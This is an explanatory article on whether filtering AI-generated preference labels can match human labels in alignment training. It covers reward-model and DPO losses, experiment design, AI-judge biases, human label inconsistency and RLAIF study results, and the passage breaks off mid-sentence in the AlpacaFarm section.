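# Whether filtering AI-labelled preference data closes the gap with human-labelled data in alignment training

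## Preference labels, the training they feed, and what "the gap" means

A preference label marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these labels in alignment training, which turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones. At first people supplied the labels, but language models now supply many of them, largely because AI labels are cheap. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent.

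AI labels don't always match the ones people would have given, which is the reason for filtering them. A filter is a rule for choosing which AI-labelled pairs to keep for training, in the hope that most of the pairs it drops are mislabelled. Experiments are needed to show whether a model trained on the remaining pairs is as good as one trained on human labels, and "as good as" has more than one meaning.

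Training on human preference labels goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and trained agents on the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with people's rankings of text. Evaluators preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. AI labels arrived in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked a language model, in multiple-choice form, which of two replies to a conversation better fit a written principle. They coined the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) for this method. Their training set combined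 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of AI and human labels is used today.

### One pair, from prompt to update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on 21 language models. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, and a person marked GPT-4's response as better.

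Training usually uses only that mark, which doesn't record why the labeller chose one response over the other. Someone who knows South African politics and someone who just likes longer answers would leave the same label on this pair. The preferred response may also be wrong, because, as Lambert points out, both responses in a pair can be. Some labelling forms ask how much better the preferred response is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers generally reduce the answer to a binary choice before training.

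To learn from marks like this, a training method needs some rule that connects them to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for that prompt. The function $r(x,y)$ gives response $y$ a score, $e$ is the constant equal to about 2.718, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In chess, a difference in Elo ratings predicts the chance of winning in much the same way.

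If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, of labels on this pair would favour the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The scores have to come from somewhere, and in the older of the two standard methods they come from a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, on average over all the labelled pairs:

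$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for the labelled winner and loser. Their scores are $s_w = r_\phi(x,y_w)$ and $s_l = r_\phi(x,y_l)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. For the South African pair, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, and a training step will widen the score difference slightly further.

Now suppose the label had wrongly named Zuma the winner. The loss on the same scores is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. The push on the scores also grows, because its strength is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the labelled winner. The strength is 0.27 for the right label and 0.73 for the wrong one. So on this pair, which the reward model already ranks correctly, a wrong label pushes 2.7 times as hard as a right one. The ratio grows with the score difference and is about 20 at a difference of 3. This is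 a decent argument for filtering but not a conclusive one, since wrong labels with no pattern tend to cancel each other out while right ones add up. Christiano and colleagues handled human error by changing the formula instead of the data. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and so limits how surprising any single label can be.

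Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model that the developer wants to align, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts and responses, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy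 could learn to produce strange responses that score well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model altogether. If a policy is the best possible one for the objective above, then simple algebra recovers the scores it was optimal for:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

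$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, and computing it would be hopelessly expensive. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left goes straight into the reward-model loss, and the result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

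Here $g(y)$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable response $y$ has become since training began. The other symbols mean the same as before, and training again uses the average over all the labelled pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the predicted probability is 0.5. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has made the Ramaphosa answer 2.7 times as probable as it was and the Zuma answer 2.7 times less probable. The logarithms are then 1 and −1. Multiplying their difference by $\beta$ gives 1, so the predicted probability is again 0.73. The earlier arithmetic for wrong labels also applies, because Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight the more the policy's implied scores contradict the pair's label.

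### Four arms, and what each contrast isolates

In an experiment on filtering, researchers train several policies from the same starting model and the same preference pairs, changing only the labels. Four of these policies matter here. The win rates below are invented and represent how often people prefer each policy's responses to the starting model's.

| Arm | Pairs used | Win rate (invented) |
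|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10,000 | 66% |
| All AI labels | 10,000 | 60% |
| Filtered AI labels | 4,000 | 63% |
| Random subset of AI labels | 4,000 | 58% |

The cleanest comparison is between human labels and all AI labels. The prompts and responses are identical and only the labels differ, so the 6-point drop comes from replacing people with an AI judge, the language model that does the labelling.

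Filtered AI labels beat all AI labels by 3 points, which may be the only number of interest to a developer with a finished filter. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter's selection, because filtering changed both which labels the policy learned from and how many. The random subset separates these effects. Discarding 6,000 pairs at random lowers the result by 2 points (60% to 58%), and using the filter to choose the remaining 4,000 raises it by 5 (58% to 63%).

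Without the random subset, a study could misjudge the filter. If the random 4,000 had also reached 63%, the filter's choices would have added nothing, and the improvement would have come from training on less data. The study could also underrate a good filter, because one that picks well but keeps too little data may only tie with the full set.

A filter usually changes which kinds of pairs remain as well as how accurate their labels are, and even the random subset doesn't separate these two effects. A filter that keeps the pairs where the judge was most confident probably keeps the easy ones, in which one response is plainly good and the other plainly bad. A fifth arm, with human labels on the same 4,000 pairs, would show how much of the remaining difference from the human arm comes from the labels and how much from the selection.

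### Three places to measure a gap

The table compares trained policies, which is the most expensive thing to compare. Researchers often measure something earlier in the process.

The earliest measure of the gap is agreement, the percentage of pairs on which the AI label matches the human one, and it requires no training. The second is reward-model accuracy, which is how often a reward model trained on AI labels scores the human-preferred response higher in pairs it has not seen. The third is the quality of the finished policy, usually given as a win rate. The judge can be a person, a gold reward model standing in for people, or another AI model. An AI judge's results are suspect when it shares the preferences of the AI that made the labels.

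Label agreement, reward-model accuracy and policy quality did not move together in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). The researchers labelled the same pairs twice with the same judge, once with a bare prompt and once with detailed instructions and a request to reason first. The detailed prompt's labels agreed with people slightly more often, 78.0% against 76.1%. But the reward model trained on those labels matched held-out human labels only 74.2% of the time, against 77.9% for the one trained on the bare-prompt labels. Human evaluators nevertheless preferred the final policy from the detailed prompt, so choosing labels by reward-model accuracy would have picked the worse set. The comparison covers only two policies, as Lee and colleagues note, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that reward-model accuracy can't substitute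 for human evaluation of the final policies.

In a second case from the same paper, on summaries, the reward model trained on human labels reached 79.3% accuracy on held-out labels, 5 points above the one trained on AI labels, but people liked the two resulting policies equally well. Part of the 5-point difference may be due to the held-out labels coming from the same source as the human training labels.

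The measures of the gap can diverge for several reasons, some of which filtering makes worse. Agreement with human labels is the easiest measure to inflate. If a judge matches people on 75% of all pairs, a filter that drops the contentious pairs might raise agreement to 90% on the rest without correcting any labels, but users will still send the policy contentious prompts.

Two sets of labels with the same level of agreement can train quite different policies, because the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". People more often make random label errors, which average out as the data grow. An AI judge more often makes systematic label errors, such as favouring longer answers, which a policy can learn as if they were part of the task.

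Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because it searches for responses that score higher than any the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues describe how this search concentrates on the regions where the reward model's scores are too high. Held-out accuracy can't detect these errors, because the held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training data.

The main test of whether filtered AI labels can replace human ones is therefore how well the trained policy performs. Agreement and reward-model accuracy help explain a result and are useful for quick screening.

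### The share of the gap closed

Experiments use different tasks and opponents, so a 3-point gain in one may be worth more than a 6-point gain in another. A ratio makes them easier to line up:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{filtered AI result} - \text{unfiltered AI result}}{\text{human result} - \text{unfiltered AI result}}$$

With the invented win rates, the share of the gap closed is (63 − 60) / (66 − 60) = 0.5, or half. A share of 0 means that filtering did not change the win rate, and 1 means that it raised the win rate to the level reached with human labels. The share is negative if filtering lowered the win rate, and above 1 if the filtered labels led to a higher win rate than the human ones.

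The measure takes its form from "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. That fraction has a different zero point from the one used here. It is 0 when the large model only matches the weak labeller, and 1 when it does as well as it would have done with correct labels. The two numbers are therefore not interchangeable. Large reward models in the study usually recovered about 10% of the gap as the study defines it, but their training labels were unfiltered, so they would score exactly 0 on the scale used here.

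A ratio like this is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the human arm had scored 61% instead of 66%, the same 3-point gain from filtering would have closed 300% of the gap. If it had scored 59%, the share would be −300%, and the filter would look very harmful despite producing the same gain. The share is meaningful only when human labels beat unfiltered AI labels by a clear margin.

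## How an AI judge labels a pair, and where it departs from people

Filtering can help only if some AI labels are worse than others, so it matters how a judge produces a label and what kinds of mistakes it makes. The procedure Lee and colleagues used to label Reddit summaries is simple enough to follow step by step.

### From prompt to soft label

The judge was PaLM 2, a Google model that could follow instructions but had no special training in judging. The prompt starts with instructions. A short version describes the model as an expert rater and instructs it to answer 1 or 2, while a long version also defines coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as a manual for human raters would. The Reddit post and the two summaries follow. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the obvious next token (the unit of text a language model predicts) is "1" or "2".

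The researchers take the model's preference from the probabilities it gives to the tokens "1" and "2", not from a written answer. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.05, with the rest spread over other tokens, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers can also have the model first explain which summary is better, then add that explanation to the prompt before reading the two probabilities.

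The model then labels the same pair with the summaries in the opposite order. Suppose summary A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so the final label, called a soft label, is 60% for A and 40% for B. A reward model can train on it with 0.6 as the target probability instead of 1. To measure agreement with people, Lee and colleagues count A as the winner.

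In this example, the judge chose whichever summary came first both times. Averaging the two results still produces a winner, but by a small margin, and some filters use that margin to decide which pairs to keep.

As with summaries, more elaborate prompts raised agreement only slightly on dialogue, where the best ones added 1.3 points for helpfulness and 2.7 for harmlessness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt for summaries cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 separately sampled explanations also lowered agreement, by 2 to 5 points depending on how random the sampling was.

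### Agreement with people, from 2023 to 2026

Model size mattered much more. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. When the order of a pair was reversed, the smallest model still picked the same position on 56% of pairs, against 21% for the middle model and 18% for the largest. These figures are dated, but the 78% deserves scrutiny because Lee and colleagues compare it with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, which makes the judge look better than a person.

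The comparison is uneven because Lee and colleagues measured the judge only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident (marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale), while the 73–77% covers the whole dataset. They applied no such restriction on dialogue, where their best prompts reached 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna et al., 2024) made a fairer comparison, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. On summaries, the judge agreed with people 63% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the judge agreed with people 72% of the time, slightly more than the 70.1% agreement among people.

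Newer judges have not greatly exceeded these figures. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a large preference dataset, AI labels matched the original human labels on 75% of pairs with an uncontroversial answer and 63% of more subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched them on 81% and 76%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 400 comparisons of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. The best setup reached 71.0% agreement, with ties counted as a third possible answer. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had users compare data-analysis reports that AI agents had written for them. Three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, matched the users' votes on 66.2%, 67.2% and 66.6% of 500 pairs.

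So judges from late 2026 score lower on this measure than PaLM 2 did in 2023. They are far more capable models, and the most likely explanation is that the pairs are harder to judge and that each human label is one user's opinion. Three models from different companies also scored within a point of each other, either because the votes limit how high any judge can score or because the judges depart from people in the same ways.

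Agreement can depend more on which pairs are labelled than on which judge labels them. *MindTailor* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench and found that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. Concrete questions also raise agreement. When the question was whether a response broke a specific rule, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found 86.7% agreement between judge and person and 88.9% between two people. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where judges graded answers for accuracy, the most human-like judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

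*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows two more ways for a judge to look better than it is. The study used ratings of software documentation and code rather than preference pairs, but both problems carry over. The first arises when researchers measure how well a judge agrees with the median of several people's ratings, then compare that score with how well individual people agree with each other. A median is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues also compared a held-out person with a median, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored lower than that person in most comparisons. For instance, on how well programmers' notes described a code change, the person scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the models scored between 0.45 and 0.54.

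The second problem is that choosing items because two raters disagreed about them makes those raters look bad and almost any third party look good. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by a wide margin on code summaries that the raters disagreed about, but when He et al. replaced it with a held-out human rater, the human showed a lead of similar size.

### Random and systematic label error

The effect of an AI judge's errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. Suppose people prefer the short answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, each with a short and a long answer. One judge gets 200 labels wrong at random, flipping a fifth of each kind, so it marks the short answer as better in 560 pairs (480 of the original 600, plus 80 flipped the other way). A second judge also gets 200 wrong, but always in favour of the long answer, so it marks the short one as better in only 400. Both judges agree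 with people 80% of the time, but a reward model trained on the first judge's labels will still learn that short answers are slightly better, while one trained on the second judge's labels will learn the opposite. In both cases, more data will reinforce the preference the model learns.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, put the distinction into a formula. They asked how far the average of $k$ estimates falls from the true average opinion of a group:

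$$\text{mean squared error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias (the average error of an estimate), $V$ is how much the errors vary around that average, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of two estimators. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows, so the bias and the variation the estimators share remain.

A panel of AI judges may disappoint because a majority vote does not remove the errors that the judges share. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges predicted human labels less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

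AI judges make random errors too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave two judges the same comparisons repeatedly, with the model version fixed and the sampling temperature at 0, settings that should make the output as repeatable as possible. One judge still gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of items and the other on about 7.5%. The instability depends heavily on the question. For GPT-4o-mini, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists flip rates from 0% on some knowledge questions to 46% on a coding question.

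The damage from labelling errors also depends on which pairs they affect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the labels used to train a reward model. When the swaps were in the clearest pairs, the model's preference flipped in 23% of cases. When they were in the closest pairs, it flipped in 40%, nearly as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random. Human and AI labellers are both most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. Random errors also do harm at high rates. With half the labels swapped, which left no information in them, the reward model still tended to score longer responses higher.

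### Four biases of AI judges

**Position** bias is the easiest to handle. If the responses are in random order, a judge that favours the first one makes errors that favour no particular kind of response, so they behave like random errors. Labelling each pair in both orders cancels much of the bias. Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, but each test pair consisted of two identical responses, which encourages a verdict of "tie". On real pairs, *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that agreement with people was 63.0% when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second.

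**Length** bias varies between judges, and some favour longer answers while others may slightly favour shorter ones. Soumik wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, and scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the long answer minus the share for the short one. Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) and GPT-4o (−0.04) leaned slightly towards the short answer, while the long one was favoured by Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) and more strongly by Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 (+0.44). With only 50 pairs, the smaller scores are hard to distinguish from zero. All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that broke off early, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

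**Formatting** had a larger effect in the same study. When the judges compared the same content in plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type, four of the five clearly favoured the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o scored only +0.10. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version much less often than the four judges did, 57% of the time on average against 73–97%, though this human sample is small.

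**Self-preference** is harder to establish, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. Raw scores can mislead. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controlled conditions. Judges may still favour their wider model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, controlled for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, and still found judges modestly more lenient towards their own family. Such favouritism matters for preference labels only if the two responses come from different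 models.

### How steady human labels are

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but human labels are unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many explained why the rejected response was better. This suggests that many of these preferences were weak, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The same people matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, on only 56.1% of pairs. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators.

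Even a single annotator can be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of cases in PRISM, the source of the South African example, and in 35.7% of cases in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Choosing between two responses side by side may well be easier than scoring them.

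In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

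People can also share a preference that a developer would not want a model to learn. Sun and colleagues found 37 pairs in which one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the three judges did so 68–78% of the time. This comparison favours the judges, because they had also decided which report was more correct, but users favoured charts in the full sample too. Where the two reports had different numbers of figures, users chose the one with more 69.7% of the time, against an average of 56.7% for the judges.

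Lambert's rule of thumb, that human labels are noisy but unbiased and AI labels are biased but less noisy, therefore holds only partly. Human labels are certainly noisy, but whether they are unbiased depends on the aim. If the aim is to predict what people choose, their choices are unbiased almost by definition, and the AI judges are wrong to undervalue charts. The systematic error is in the human labels if the aim is correct analysis.

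AI labels usually vary less than human labels, but they are not always more biased. Amin and colleagues asked people and models to estimate what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The models' estimates varied less than people's and were less biased, since people tended to guess too low. A single model estimate came about as close to the group's true average as the pooled opinions of three to five group members. The study tested predictions of average opinion about toxicity, and results from He and colleagues on software ratings show that the advantage doesn't extend to every task.

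### The ceiling on agreement

If human labels contain errors, even a perfect judge will disagree with some of them. Suppose two people agree on 75% of pairs. Assume that every pair has one better response, that each person picks it with the same probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.85$$

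Each person is right with probability $p \approx 0.85$. A judge that is never wrong matches a single human label only when the person is right, so it agrees with the labels about 85% of the time. A judge that is right with probability $q$ matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. Setting this to 0.80 gives $q \approx 0.92$. A judge with 80% agreement would therefore be right more often than the people who supplied the labels, and in about two thirds of the disagreements the person would be wrong.

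*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version of this correction. The table applies the simple version to studies that measured both kinds of agreement.

| Pairs | Judge–human agreement | Human–human agreement | Implied accuracy of judge | Implied accuracy of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Bansal and colleagues) | 63% | 69% | 71% | 81% |
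| Helpful dialogue (Bansal and colleagues) | 72% | 70.1% | 85% | 82% |
| Uncontroversial pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 75% | 81% | 82% | 89% |
| Subjective pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 63% | 76% | 68% | 86% |

The last two columns are rough, partly because the formula ignores the ties that Bansal and colleagues allowed. They do show how much the judge's estimated accuracy depends on how often people agree with each other. If people agreed on 75% of Lee and colleagues' pairs, their 78% would imply a judge that is right 90% of the time. But annotators felt confident about those pairs, so people may have agreed more often. If they agreed on 90% of them, the same 78% would imply an accuracy of only 81%.

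The estimated ceiling on how often a judge can match single human labels depends most on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half the pairs and the other half are toss-ups, on which people split evenly. Two people will still agree 75% of the time, but no judge can match single human labels more than 75% of the time, because nothing predicts how a person will label a toss-up. Agreement of 80% would then be impossible. With a mix of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling lies somewhere between 75% and 85%, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out where.

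People also differ in reliability. Putting the 56.1% agreement that Wu measured on HH-RLHF into the formula gives a ceiling of 67%, but Lee and colleagues' judge reached 69.1% and 72.1% on data from the same collection. The most likely reason is that Wu's participants were less reliable than the original annotators, so their agreement rate is weak evidence of how good the original labels are. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error pattern for each annotator and gives split votes less weight in training, whereas standard methods treat a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 one.

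Errors may not be independent either. If two people are both misled by the better-looking charts, they agree without being right, and the formula overstates their accuracy. If the judge makes the same mistake, its wrong label counts as correct.

Comparing a judge with people also assumes that each pair has a right answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that the judge with the best accuracy against a group of people always predicts their majority vote. The majority vote is a workable definition of "right", but it counts a 52–48 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. More labels wouldn't average this disagreement away, because it isn't an error.

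## Policies trained on unfiltered AI labels against policies trained on human labels

People could like a policy trained on an AI judge's labels just as much as one trained on human labels, even if the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs. Filtering would then have no gap to close. The two experiments that test this most directly had different results. One found no clear gap on two tasks and an advantage for AI labels on a third. The other found that AI labels brought only about half the improvement that human labels did.

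### Three tasks, two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues ran the larger experiment, using about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI and two Anthropic datasets of more than 40,000 pairs each, one for helpful dialogue and one for harmless dialogue. All the pairs already had human labels, and PaLM 2 L, the largest model in the PaLM 2 family, labelled them again. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, without filtering either set. They then used each reward model to train a separate policy with reinforcement learning. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family.

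Human evaluators ranked the policies' answers to new prompts. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe. The win rates under "AI labels" and "Human labels" are against the starting model before reinforcement learning. Figures in brackets are corrected for length.

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels | AI labels against human labels |
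|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) | 50% (47%) |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) | 52% (50%) |
| Harmless dialogue, harmless rate | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) | – |

People liked the policies trained on unfiltered AI labels and those trained on human labels about equally, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. The differences were not statistically significant, but they may not be zero.

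Both policies learned to write more. Their summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the starting model. To correct for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts which of two answers wins from the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. This removed more than half of each policy's advantage on summaries. The correction is rough, and a longer summary may be better because it includes more of the post. But it reduced both advantages by the same amount, so length doesn't explain why the two policies performed equally well.

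The way the researchers chose the final version of each policy may have narrowed the gap. They took four high-scoring versions, had a language model estimate how often each beat the starting model, and looked at about a dozen examples. An AI judge therefore had some influence on the human-label policy too.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries side by side. The human-label policy sometimes made up plausible details, such as an age of 20 for an author who hadn't given one. The AI-label policy wrote some run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?", which the author had not asked. When evaluators blindly ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two policies' scores did not differ significantly, so these faults may not reflect a general difference between them.

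Harmless dialogue is the only task with a clear difference, with a harmless rate 12 points higher for the policy trained on AI labels. However, this rate does not measure usefulness. A policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, so some of the 12 points could come from extra refusals.

These results leave little gap for filtering to close. On harmless dialogue, AI labels already did better than human ones, so any improvement from filtering would make the share of the gap closed negative.

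### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human labels less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmless dialogue, and it was also lower for summaries. Even so, the policies trained with them did as well as or better than the policies trained with human-label reward models.

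The human training and test labels came from the same source, which may explain part of this, because a reward model can gain accuracy by learning habits of the original annotators that new evaluators don't share. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different versions of PaLM 2 XS. The researchers tried both versions with both sets of labels, and accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points, so the difference in versions explains little.

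Accuracy also gives all mistakes the same weight. Ranking two nearly equal summaries the wrong way round lowers accuracy as much as preferring a terrible summary to an excellent one, but it does almost no harm to the policy, since either summary is a good example to learn from.

The summary task offers more evidence, because Lee and colleagues trained policies on three different sets of AI labels.

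| Labels | Agreement with people | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over starting model | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, bare prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Among the AI labels, neither agreement with human labels nor reward-model accuracy predicts how well the policy did. The smallest judge's labels matched human labels far less often than the largest judge's bare-prompt labels did, yet the policy trained on them had a higher win rate before length correction and the same win rate after it.

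Evaluators did, however, prefer the detailed-prompt policy to the bare-prompt one 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues think this suggests that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the policy. But if 2 points of agreement matter that much, losing 15 points by switching to the smallest judge should have harmed the policy more than it did. Chance is a simpler explanation. The detailed-prompt recipe won 71% of comparisons with the starting model in one evaluation but 67% in the evaluation that included the bare-prompt policy, so results for a single recipe can vary by more than the gap between human and AI labels.

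If label quality has little effect on policies for this task, a filter that raised agreement from 78% to 90% might not improve them.

How training used the judge mattered at least as much as who made the labels. In a variant without labelled pairs or a reward model, PaLM 2 XS scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time (65% after the length correction), and evaluators preferred it to the policy trained on the same small judge's labels 60% of the time.

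Adding AI labels to human ones did not help. A policy trained with a reward model that used both sets beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone in the same evaluation. The combined policy beat the human-label policy in 48% of direct comparisons. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### A 5-point gap in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, also changed only the labels, and they did find a gap. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers, then had it write two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. They collected one set of labels for these pairs from crowdworkers and another from GPT-4 with a single prompt. A third set came from a pool of 13 differently prompted AI judges, and the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels at random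 to imitate human inconsistency.

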